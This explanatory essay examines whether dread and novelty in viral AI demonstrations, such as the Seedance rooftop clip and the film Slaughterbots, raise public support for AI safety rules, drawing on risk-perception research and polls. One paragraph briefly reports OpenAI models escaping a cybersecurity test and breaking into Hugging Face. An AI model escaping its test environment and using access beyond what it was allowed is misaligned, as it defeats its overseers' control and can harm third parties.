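# How Dread and Novelty in Viral AI Demonstrations Affect Public Support for Safety Regulation

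## What is a viral AI demonstration, and what could it change?

A viral AI demonstration is a widely shared display of what an AI system can do. Some come from companies and users showing off a new product, some from campaigners warning the public, and some from failures that come to light. Safety regulation means binding public rules intended to reduce harm from AI, such as required testing, incident reporting, licences, pauses or bans. It is hard to predict whether a demonstration will change what people want from such rules, because it can produce opposite reactions, sometimes in the same person.

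In February 2026 the Irish filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a 15-second clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting on a rooftop, made with Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. According to Deseret News (2026), the clip drew millions of views and a demand from the Motion Picture Association that ByteDance stop infringing its members' copyrights. The Star's *Viral AI video of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise shakes Hollywood* (2026) quotes the screenwriter Rhett Reese, who was "blown away" because the clip looked so professional and added, "That's exactly why I'm scared." A viewer who feels both admiration and fear might want rules out of fear and still want the tool out of admiration. Hollywood soon showed both reactions. The Miami Herald's *China-backed AI tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads* describes filmmakers and executives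 eager to adopt Seedance a few months after the uproar.

Psychologists who study risk distinguish two qualities that make a hazard alarming. Dread is the degree to which it feels uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. Novelty is the degree to which it feels new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. Impressiveness is a separate quality, and a demonstration can have any mixture of the three.

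### Showcases, staged warnings and disclosed incidents

The rooftop clip is a product showcase, a display that presents an AI system's abilities to their best advantage and so invites exaggeration. Robinson said he had typed only a two-line prompt. Redmond (2026) reported in *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham* that the software developer Aron Peterson had looked at Seedance's website and quickly found green-screen footage of two stuntmen performing the same choreography. Peterson concluded that the generator had probably worked from that footage and pictures of the actors' faces. If he is right, the clip shows a much smaller ability than Reese believed. Reese's alarm was still real, and a showcase's effect on opinion depends on what viewers believe about it.

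*Slaughterbots* is a staged film about attacks that have not happened, made to help prevent them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released it in November 2017 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. It opens with the chief executive of a fictional company showing a live audience a tiny drone that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge. The drone blows open a mannequin's skull, and the film goes on to show worse. Russell told Crowder (2017) that every drone in the film was computer-generated. He had wanted a video because he and his colleagues were failing to explain the risks of autonomous weapons to the public and to officials. One senior US defence official had assured him, in all seriousness, that there was no danger of a *Terminator*-style takeover, but Russell was worried that one person could launch as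 many such weapons as they liked.

The film's makers wanted support for a global ban on killer robots, Common Dreams (2017) reported, and they screened it in Geneva while government experts were meeting there to discuss such weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021) reports more than 70 million views for the film, but that is the producer's own count, and it doesn't measure whether the film changed viewers' minds. Jones (2021), writing for the institute in *Special Newsletter*, acknowledged that some critics called the scenario unrealistic. Russell replied to Crowder that the components already existed and that a crash programme could probably combine them in under two years.

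A disclosed incident is a real failure that becomes public. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) noted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited and that many people called the episode a "warning shot", meaning a limited failure that might alert the public and governments to greater danger. An incident is stronger evidence than a film because it really happened. But incidents usually lack pictures, and the public may never hear of them. Booth pointed out that no law had required OpenAI to disclose this one.

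These kinds overlap. The first scene of *Slaughterbots* imitates a product showcase, and the Seedance clip frightened people even though it wasn't meant as a warning. The maker's intent is therefore a poor guide to how viewers respond.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Someone who says a demonstration "changed public opinion" may mean that it changed any of four things. Perceived risk is how risky people judge AI to be, whatever the measured or expert-estimated risk. Support for rules is whether they favour a given regulation. Salience is how much the issue is on their minds and how highly they rank it against other issues. Political action is what they do about it, by signing, donating, writing to a representative or voting. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the survey research by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), similarly distinguishes what people think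 about AI from how they feel about it, neither of which translates directly into how they act.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured both perceived risk and support for regulation among American adults. It found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

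Salience looks much lower, and it depends heavily on how it is measured. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll that asked registered voters directly about AI regulation. In that poll, 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address and another 37% very urgent, but they did not have to rank it against other problems. AI looks less pressing when polls compare issues. Blue Rose Research (2026) placed it 29th of 39 issues in importance. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, a survey reported in *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the leading priorities in Gallup's polling were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.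 AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a poll on the public's priorities for the coming year, asked respondents to name up to five issues in their own words, so AI could appear only if they thought of it without prompting.

A hypothetical bus driver in Ohio sees the rooftop clip on her phone. She would have rated the danger from AI at three out of ten before watching, and now rates it at six. She tells a pollster that AI companies should have to meet safety standards, but she would have said the same last week. Asked what the government should work on, she still names rent, her mother's medical bills and petrol prices. She doesn't write to anyone about AI. A survey would find that the clip had a large effect on her worry, but no effect on her support for safety standards, her priorities or her political activity.

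Her fear could also leave her views on policy unchanged for a reason unrelated to her earlier opinions. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI tool that builds personal what-if scenarios meant to make distant policy risks feel close. The scenarios made consequences concrete but sometimes left institutions and policy causes abstract. In one of its studies, 13% of the responses about the tool's failures described attention going to a personal predicament instead of science funding. A screenwriter who pictures losing his job may likewise think about his job and not about licensing rules for AI developers.

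Support for regulation can also rise without a change in beliefs about AI's consequences. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compared surveys from 2022 and 2023. The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, but there was no statistically significant change in their expectations about AI's effects or their views on specific measures such as a robot tax. Local officials are not the general public, but these results suggest that perceived risk is not a reliable measure of support for regulation.

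Action is the least predictable of the four. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI chatbots spend about seven minutes trying to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two studies, this raised signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral. The versions of the conversation that most changed people's opinion of a petition did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second, though so few data points cannot exclude a moderate link. It is more informative that opinion moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly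 among people who already did. A demonstration might likewise lead existing supporters to sign a petition without changing the overall level of support.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to see different material and compares their answers. The groups should be alike on average in age, politics and prior worry, so any difference in their answers beyond ordinary sampling error must come from the material. For example, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a study of climate communication, gave 1,654 participants either a factual climate report or a letter written by AI in the voice of a person or child living in the future. Compared with the report, the letters did not significantly increase support for climate policy or willingness to donate to a reforestation charity. This comparison measures only what the vivid letter adds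 to plain information. Both texts may still have changed people's answers relative to reading nothing.

Experiments of this kind are the best evidence that a piece of material causes a change, but they capture only part of what happens when material goes viral. Participants usually answer soon after exposure. They are also often paid for their attention, while people scrolling through a feed can skip what they see. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a limit on their own findings. A survey also cannot easily reproduce the argument that follows a clip, which may include news coverage, a trade association's statement and a debunking a week later.

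Random assignment also supports causal claims only about what the researchers randomise. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and asked them to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals whose features varied randomly. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation. That preference was strongest among people who saw AI as risky and unpredictable. But the researchers did not randomise those perceptions, so the second finding is a correlation, and making someone more fearful might not change their choices.

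In a repeated poll, researchers ask new samples the same question over time. This measures opinion after people have shared and argued about what they saw, and it can show whether a change lasts, but it cannot easily identify the cause. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in October 2026, six points more than in December 2025. The Seedance clip, the Hugging Face breach and a great deal of other AI news all fell in that interval, and there is no way to calculate how much each contributed to the increase. Chance may also have contributed, since two polls with samples of 1,000 can differ by about four points even when opinion hasn't changed. Small changes in wording, sampling or timing can also produce such differences. Dreksler and colleagues found a shortage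 of high-quality studies that track the same attitudes over time.

A before-and-after survey of a single audience sits between the two methods. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% after a public talk and discussion at Harvard. The short interval makes the event the likely cause. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and their initial median of 50% suggests how unusual they were.

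Historians can compare AI with earlier technologies that frightened people, above all nuclear power and biotechnology. Only this approach allows them to follow the whole sequence, over years or decades, from a shocking event through public alarm to legislation or inaction. But there are few cases, each has many causes, and historians know how the cases ended before choosing them. They also have to justify the comparison with AI in each case, since a reactor accident forces evacuations and a film clip does not.

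All of these methods are subject to the ceiling effect, which makes an increase hard to measure when nearly everyone already gives the highest answer. If 86% of a sample supports safety standards, a demonstration can raise support by at most 14 points, and the remaining people are probably the hardest to persuade. This may have happened in the survey of local officials, where agreement rose nine points among Democrats, from 75%, and much more among Republicans, who started lower. The difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant, so the ceiling effect is only a plausible explanation.

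Researchers can make increases in support easier to detect by asking questions that are harder to agree with. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% called it important to establish guardrails for AI, but when respondents had to choose among four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety and 47% wanted them to slow down. The 30% figure leaves plenty of room to measure an increase. Even a question that starts at 86% support would clearly show a decrease if demonstrations caused one.

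### Rival expectations

Many people who stage or publicise warnings expect alarm to raise support for regulation. In 2017, Russell reasoned that people did not want a ban because they did not grasp the danger, and that a film could make them grasp it. Lundgren and Tallberg found a correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation, which is consistent with his reasoning, but a cautious temperament could also produce both. According to a discussion of polling in The Argument, opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. One participant compared AI with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the US ruling that had protected abortion rights, when earlier polls had given little hint of how strongly voters would react. That comparison suits a harmful incident better than a film or a showcase, because the loss of a legal right changed people's lives directly.

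Others would expect awe to lower support for regulation. A viewer who sees a machine produce in seconds what used to take a film crew may conclude that the technology is useful and want access to it. Someone impressed by a foreign product may also worry that strict rules at home would let a rival take the lead. On this account, a showcase somewhat weakens support for regulation even when it frightens its first viewers, because the technology is still useful after the fear fades. Filmmakers' later interest in Seedance fits this account, but people can adopt a tool and still want rules for it. Navigator Research found that even AI's heaviest users wanted more regulation.

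One could also expect neither reaction to matter much, because most people already favour regulation and a demonstration mainly shows them something they were prepared to believe. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of the relationships among survey answers, provides some evidence for this. It found that awareness of AI did not translate directly into support for policy, which depended more on trust, perceived risk and the credibility of institutions. If so, a clip that only makes people more aware of AI should barely change their support for regulation. It could still change how important they consider AI as an issue, which has far more room to rise. Blue Rose Research ranked AI only 29th among the public's concerns, although no other issue had gained as much importance over the preceding year.

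## Do people want stricter rules for hazards they dread or find unfamiliar?

In the late 1970s, psychologists at Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, asked people about dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nerve gas. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it, while unfamiliarity made much less difference. People who expect frightening demonstrations to raise support for AI rules can cite this finding, but it compares different hazards, whereas a viral clip would have to change how one person feels about one technology.

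### How psychologists map hazards

In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk society accepts from data on accidents and economic benefits. He assumed that people had found roughly the right balance by trial and error. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people directly instead. In their study, 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, judged 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power.

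Some participants judged each item's risk of death. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 20 meant twice as risky. Others judged benefits in the same way. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to become. Under the instructions, an unacceptable risk called for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice". Finally, participants rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it harms them, how well the people exposed understand it, how well science understands it, how far skill can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether it provokes gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

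The researchers then took the mean of all the participants' ratings for each hazard on each scale. This left a table of 30 hazards by nine scales, with no individuals in it. Many of the columns rose and fell together. Hazards that people saw as voluntary, for example, they also tended to see as controllable and well understood. Factor analysis uses such overlaps to replace many correlated scales with a few underlying dimensions, called factors. With two factors, it approximates a hazard's standardised average rating on any one scale, z, as

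z ≈ aU + bD

where U and D are the hazard's scores on the two factors. The weights a and b, called loadings, measure how strongly that scale belongs to each factor. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with new participants, and in their data the scale for gut-level dread had a loading of 0.90 on D and only −0.20 on U.

Psychologists now call the two factors unknown risk and dread risk. Together they accounted for 80% of the variation in the 1978 averages. The names don't fit that study's results perfectly, because gut-level dread loaded slightly more strongly on the factor later called unknown risk (0.67) than on the one later called dread risk (0.60).

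*Rating the Risks*, a follow-up by the same group, added students, members of a business club and risk experts. Nuclear power stood out from the other hazards, scoring at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic, unlike X-rays, which also involve radiation. League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while the business club ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, while an official safety study had estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident.

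The group then ran a larger study in which 175 people rated 90 hazards on 18 characteristics (as described in Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993, *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*). Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology rated high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), an overview in *Science*, presented this line of research as a basis for anticipating how the public will respond to hazards.

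### Dread, demand for rules and signal value

In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared hazards' positions on the map with how strictly people wanted them regulated. Dread was the most important factor. People judged the hazards they dreaded most to be the riskiest, and most wanted those hazards made safer and strictly regulated. This pattern suggests that people would want tighter control of nerve gas, which they dreaded but considered well understood, than of microwave ovens, which at the time they found unfamiliar but not especially dreadful.

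Unfamiliarity matters more once something goes wrong. An accident with few victims can still alarm people if it suggests that nobody understands the technology well enough to control it. An accident's signal value is how likely it makes worse events seem. Slovic and colleagues had in mind the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation of the industry.

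In the first test of this idea, 21 women rated ten invented accidents. In one, a bus skidded on ice and killed 27 people, but the accident revealed nothing new about the risks of buses. In another, a partial meltdown inside a reactor killed one person and suggested a wider fault. The women's ratings of suffering and grief rose with the number of deaths. Their worry, and the effort and money they thought should go into investigating the accident and preventing another, depended on how informative the accident was, not on how many people it killed.

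In a second study, 78 students imagined an accident that killed one or two people for each of 30 hazards, and rated how far it would serve as a warning of similar or worse accidents. Across the hazards, these ratings of "signal value" correlated .58 with dread, .71 with unfamiliarity, and .92 with a weighted combination of the two. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences in signal value that each accounts for, which is about 34% for dread alone, about 50% for unfamiliarity alone, and about 85% for both together. The separate shares nearly add up to the joint one, so each factor makes its own contribution.

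The students were judging what an accident would mean, not choosing laws. But the result suggests that novelty could still matter, because the first visible failure of an unfamiliar technology looks informative. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fits that description better than the Seedance rooftop clip, which frightened people because the technology worked well.

### Averages of hazards and differences between people

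Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, became the most persistent critic of this research. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argued that it leaves most of the variation in perceived risk and policy attitudes unexplained. From several decades of studies, he concluded that novelty and dread both explain little, and that researchers had measured dread badly. He discounted the repeated replications because almost all the studies had used the same method, which he considered misleading. He also thought the scales left things out, such as the feeling that a technology tampers with nature, which Sjöberg (2002) identified in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*.

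Much of the dispute is about how to average the ratings. In this invented example, four people rate three hazards from 1 to 7. The first number in each cell is how much the person dreads the hazard, and the second is how strict they want the rules to be.

| | Lawnmowers | Dams | Nerve gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Ben | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 |
| Chloe | 3, 1 | 5, 3 | 7, 5 |
| Dev | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |
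| **Average** | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 |

The averages lie on a straight line, so across hazards the correlation between dread and the strictness people want is 1. But among the people rating dams, the correlation is 0. Chloe and Dev dread dams more than Ana and Ben do, yet both pairs want an average strictness of 4. The correlation among people is also 0 for lawnmowers and for nerve gas.

Both patterns can be true because they have different causes. Everyone agrees that nerve gas is more terrible than a lawnmower and needs tighter rules. Chloe and Dev are more nervous people, while Ben and Dev are fonder of rules, and the two traits are unrelated. If a film about a collapsing dam made Ana as nervous as Chloe, her dread of dams would rise from 3 to 5, but the strictness she wants would stay at 3. We could not have predicted this by comparing Ana's answers across hazards, because her dread and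 the strictness she wants rise together perfectly from lawnmowers to nerve gas.

Real data show a milder version of the same gap. Slovic and colleagues, who invented the method, found it early on when they reanalyzed 95 laypeople's ratings of 30 hazards. Across the hazard averages, dread correlated .68 with perceived risk. Among people rating the same hazard, the correlation averaged .19, and it was .24 for nuclear power. The share of variation in perceived risk that dread accounted for therefore fell from 46% across hazard averages to about 4% among people rating the same hazard.

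Those figures concern perceived risk rather than support for rules. Perceived risk correlated .81 with wanting the risk reduced across hazards, and .43 on average within a single hazard. For nuclear power, the correlation was .58, compared with .24 between dread and perceived risk, so people who rated nuclear power as riskier also tended to want its risk reduced more. If dread affected that desire only through perceived risk, the correlation between the two would be only about .14 (.24 × .58). Dread might also act directly, in which case the correlation would be higher.

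Slovic and colleagues reasonably replied that averaging removes much of the noise that careless answers and personal habits in using a rating scale add to individual responses. Also, if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot correlate with anything else across people. They cited a 1982 survey that avoided this problem by recruiting people likely to disagree about nuclear power, including Sierra Club members, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers. Many of the familiar relationships between risk characteristics, perceived risk and desired risk reappeared across its 367 respondents. This is evidence that the pattern can exist among people as well as hazards. But environmentalists and nuclear engineers differ in much besides dread, so the survey could not isolate dread's effect.

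When critics stopped averaging answers, they had also usually switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. The invented example shows that these are separate changes. Its twelve unaveraged pairs of answers have a correlation of .73. Averaging raises that to 1, and comparing only people's answers about one hazard lowers it to 0. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, analysed threats to the environment both with and without averaging. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) followed their approach with more traditional hazards in Santiago, Chile, and separated the two changes. Each caused a similar reduction in how much the factors could explain.

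So averaging inflates the correlations, but part of their apparent collapse comes from asking a different question. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) defended the method further, arguing that factors of the classic kind may explain differences among people better than critics had supposed. For a viral demonstration, differences among people matter more because everyone who watches the clip is judging the same technology.

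### Which parts of the pattern recur?

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited participants online in 2013 and analyzed answers from 75 Americans. The participants ranked the 30 original hazards by risk in much the same order as the League members had (rank correlation .83). The same two factors emerged, and dread now accounted for 37% of the variation in the ratings, up from 21%. Nuclear power had dropped from an outlier on the unknown factor to tenth of the 30 hazards, but its rating for gut-level dread was still the highest. People had apparently become more familiar with reactors over the decades without becoming much less afraid of them.

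The 1978 finding closest to public demand for rules did not recur in 2013. In 1978, the riskier people thought a hazard was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of .75 among those who had first rated benefits and .66 among those who had first rated risks. In 2013 the correlations were .25 and .19, and neither differed significantly from zero. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list but, on average, wanted almost no reduction in that risk.

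There are reasons to be cautious about this failure. The study covered only 30 hazards, so a moderate link is still quite possible despite the correlation of .25. Participants who had rated risks first wanted skiing to be about 12 times safer but nuclear power only 2.5 times safer, which raises doubts about how well they understood the question. They also found 66% of the risks already acceptable, compared with 40% in 1978, perhaps because tighter regulation had made many of the hazards safer. Someone who values the current rules on pesticides may see no need to reduce the risk further, so this measure can miss support for existing regulation.

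There is little evidence that novelty has an effect of its own. Gregory and Mendelsohn reanalysed the averages for 84 of the hazards in the larger study, leaving out items such as terrorism and warfare. Newer hazards inspired more dread, but once the analysis accounted for other qualities, including the threat to future generations, newness had no significant effect on either dread or perceived risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that newer hazards seemed riskier with the other eight scales held constant, but that hazards scoring high on the unknown factor as a whole seemed less risky. Their nine scales overlap heavily and they studied few hazards, so the apparent effect of any one scale depends a good deal on which others are in the analysis.

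Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that people dread a hazard less when it has benefits. Other things equal, a hazard rated one standard deviation higher on personal pleasure scored 0.38 standard deviations lower on dread. Economic benefits also lowered dread, though somewhat less. The number of deaths people expected from a hazard in an average year had no significant effect on dread. The researchers concluded that people have already subtracted some of a hazard's benefits when they rate its risk. If that is right, a demonstration that impresses viewers with a tool they would enjoy using might reduce their dread of it, even though the same footage disturbs them.

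How much protection people want may depend less on how risky something seems than on how bad the worst outcome would be. In *Consequences of perceived risk*, Sjöberg (1999) found that people rated some trivial risks, such as catching a cold, as high as or higher than fatal ones, such as getting AIDS. Perceived risk mostly followed the probability of harm, while demand for risk reduction mostly followed its severity. A study of home insurance customers gave the same result. People who worry more about a risk also don't always want more done about it. In a study of transport risks by Lund, Nordfjærn and Rundmo, the youngest adults worried more than older ones about injuries from private transport but wanted less done to reduce the risk.

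### From the map to a single viewer

After seeing the rooftop clip, the hypothetical bus driver in Ohio dreaded AI more and doubled her estimate of its danger. The studies behind the hazard map can't support a prediction that she will now want stricter rules, because they compared hazards with one another, or people with one another, at a single point in time. None of them raised a person's dread and then checked whether that person's views on regulation had changed.

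The correlation could arise in several ways. Dread may increase the wish for rules, and noise in individual answers may have hidden how strongly. A third factor, such as distrust of large companies, may produce both. Or people who already favour strict control may come to describe a technology as uncontrollable and catastrophic because that is how their side talks about it. All three would produce the same correlation, so a survey experiment is needed to tell them apart.

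## How much dread and novelty do people see in AI, and does either predict support for rules?

On psychologists' scales, people rate generative AI as both dreaded and unfamiliar, as an earlier generation rated nuclear reactors. But they don't necessarily think it is very risky, and perceived risk is more closely linked to support for AI rules than anything else researchers have measured alongside it. Perceived benefit might reduce that support, but the evidence is mixed.

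### AI on the hazard map

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in IT. The workers judged seven digital hazards: malware, phishing, identity theft, credential theft, sharing information on social media, browsing the internet and generative AI. For each hazard, they rated the overall risk from 1 to 7, then answered five questions about dread, such as whether people can control the harm and whether it could be fatal, and four about novelty, such as whether the risk is new and whether experts understand it.

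Most of the hazards scored high on dread and low on novelty, but generative AI scored high on both. It differed from the others more in novelty than in dread, since the workers also dreaded malware and identity theft. Yet they rated generative AI and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven hazards, and rated malware and the two kinds of theft near the top of the risk scale.

The descriptions that participants read may explain part of this. They read that malware was software "capable of causing damage to a computer system" and that phishing was a trick used by criminals. The description of generative AI covered its output of images, text and video and named ChatGPT and similar products, but mentioned no harm, so participants were comparing a tool with several crimes. They may also have based their risk ratings on how likely harm was, as Sjöberg's participants mostly did, and their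 dread ratings on how bad it could get.

For every hazard in the same survey, workers who dreaded it more also rated it riskier. Novelty was only weakly related to riskiness, and for some hazards the relationship was not distinguishable from chance. Carbone and colleagues didn't ask about regulation, but they did ask about precautions, such as checking where a link leads before clicking on it. The group that took the fewest precautions had medium to high levels of both dread and novelty.

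A much larger set of ratings, the Basel Risk Norms, covers 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) asked 1,506 people to rate riskiness and another 2,360 to rate the items on nine scales much like those of 1978. Each item received about 150 risk ratings and 47 ratings on each scale. Participants finished in October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out, so their views of AI are now mainly of historical interest. Hussain and colleagues aimed to predict perceived risk in general and did not discuss AI's position.

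In their results, one dimension accounted for most of the variation in the nine scales and correlated .82 with perceived risk. Dread and fatality belonged to it, as expected, but newness and unfamiliarity were related to it at least as closely as to the second dimension, where the classic map would put them. Across a thousand hazards, then, the frightening ones were often also the poorly understood ones, which makes it harder to attribute a separate effect to novelty.

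### Perceived risk and support for bans

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. They measured perceived risk by averaging people's agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. They measured support for bans by averaging agreement with a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train it, and a global ban on developing sentient AI. Americans averaged 4.6 on perceived risk and 4.7 on support for bans, both somewhat above the midpoint of 4.

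The researchers then estimated how support differs between people who perceive different levels of risk but are alike in age, gender, race, income, education, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in government, AI companies and AI itself. They expressed the result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. People one standard deviation higher on perceived risk were 0.59 standard deviations higher on support for bans and 0.49 higher on support for slowing AI development. All other predictors were much weaker. For example, the figure for trust in AI technologies was −0.16 for bans. Adding perceived risk to the analysis raised the share of the variation in support for bans that it explained from 20% to 46%.

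Perceived risk also predicts support for milder policies. In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, people who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it "requires regulation". Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms made no significant difference.

There is less evidence on novelty, and it depends on what novelty means. Lundgren and Tallberg found a link between seeing AI as unpredictable and putting safety first. They also found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, which suggests that support doesn't come from personal ignorance. In the American data, people who encountered AI and AI news more often were slightly less supportive of bans, with a correlation of −.12, but the difference disappeared after accounting for trust and perceived risk. People can know a lot about AI and still believe that nobody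 can predict where it will lead. That belief may matter more for policy than whether AI feels strange, and a demonstration could strengthen it even among viewers who use AI every day.

The figure of 0.59 invites a calculation. Suppose a viral demonstration raised perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations, about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. If the coefficient described cause and effect, support for bans would rise by

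0.59 × 0.2 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations,

or about a fifth of a point. If answers followed a bell curve, this would carry roughly four people in every hundred across the midpoint, from opposing bans to favouring them. An effect of that size would be politically noticeable but hard to detect in an ordinary poll.

Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their data could not test causes. The simplest of several reasons not to infer causation is that a hidden trait, such as a cautious temperament, could raise both perceived risk and support for bans. The two had a simple correlation of .64. A temperament that correlated .8 with each would produce exactly that figure (.8 × .8 = .64), even if neither affected the other. Temperament is unlikely to correlate that strongly with both, so it probably isn't the whole explanation, but a more believable correlation of .5 with each would still account for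 .25 of the .64.

The wording of the questionnaire may also have strengthened the link. Agreeing with any of the four risk statements meant seeing more risk, and agreeing with any of the three ban statements meant supporting a ban, so people who tend to agree with survey statements would score high on both. The measure of support for slowing AI down had a smaller coefficient, and it included one statement for which agreeing meant opposing a slowdown. A tendency to agree would produce this pattern, but the ban and slowdown measures also differ in other ways.

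Even if the link is causal for some risks, it might not apply to a particular clip. The four statements concern extinction and harm to people. The Seedance rooftop fight may have worried viewers about actors' jobs or faked evidence instead, and the survey doesn't show how those worries affect support for a ban on superhuman AI. The survey also recorded each person's views only once, so a coefficient of 0.59 is compatible with the hypothetical bus driver in Ohio, who doubled her estimate of AI's danger and wanted the same rules as before.

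### The affect heuristic

In surveys, people who consider a technology risky tend to consider it less useful, a pattern that Alhakami and Slovic described in 1994, even though risky activities often survive because they bring large benefits. One explanation is the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge both risks and benefits from a single good or bad feeling. Someone who feels good about self-driving cars, for example, will rate their benefits high and their dangers low.

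Hussain and colleagues found signs that feelings matter to perceived risk in ways the classic scales don't capture. They compared the risk ratings with existing data on the emotions that words carry, such as fear, disgust and joy. The emotional measures had an average absolute correlation of .40 with riskiness, compared with about .25 for measures of how concrete or common a word is. Some of the link between emotion and riskiness remained after they accounted for all nine psychometric scales, including dread.

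For AI, the most detailed evidence on risk and benefit comes from Germany. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, such as making medical diagnoses, determining warfare or being humorous. Each of 1,100 participants rated a random 15 of them on how likely, risky and useful they were, and how positive or negative they were overall. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average scenario scored 35 for risk, −5 for usefulness and −20 overall.

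Participants generally rated riskier scenarios as less useful, with a correlation of −.52 across scenarios. One exception was AI that creates valuable art, which they considered among the safest but gave the second-lowest benefit score, −38. The link between risk and benefit didn't shrink when the researchers compared people instead of scenarios, unlike the link between dread and perceived risk in the older studies. People who saw more risk in AI saw less benefit in it, with a correlation of −.64, although each person's score was an average over 15 scenarios, which removes much of the noise.

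Benefit mattered more than risk for the overall judgment. With both in the analysis, the coefficient was about 0.7 for benefit and −0.5 for risk, and together they accounted for 96% of the variation between scenarios. That high figure partly reflects the use of averages and the fact that participants gave all the ratings for a scenario together. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 119 academic AI experts, found that experts gave risk even less weight relative to benefit. Neither study asked about rules, and people who view AI favourably may still support regulating it.

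These results fit the affect heuristic but don't prove it. Someone who believes that AI diagnoses are accurate has a good reason to call them both useful and safe, whatever they feel about AI in general. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations only if it changed just what people believe about benefits and then measured perceived risk.

The likelihood ratings are also relevant to demonstrations, because a demonstration mainly shows viewers that AI can do something. Across the scenarios, likelihood had no significant relationship with risk, benefit or overall judgment. People who expected more of the scenarios to come true saw slightly more risk (.21) and benefit (.14), but were no more positive or negative overall. So a clip might convince viewers that an ability is real without much changing whether they approve of it.

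### Two routes from a demonstration to support

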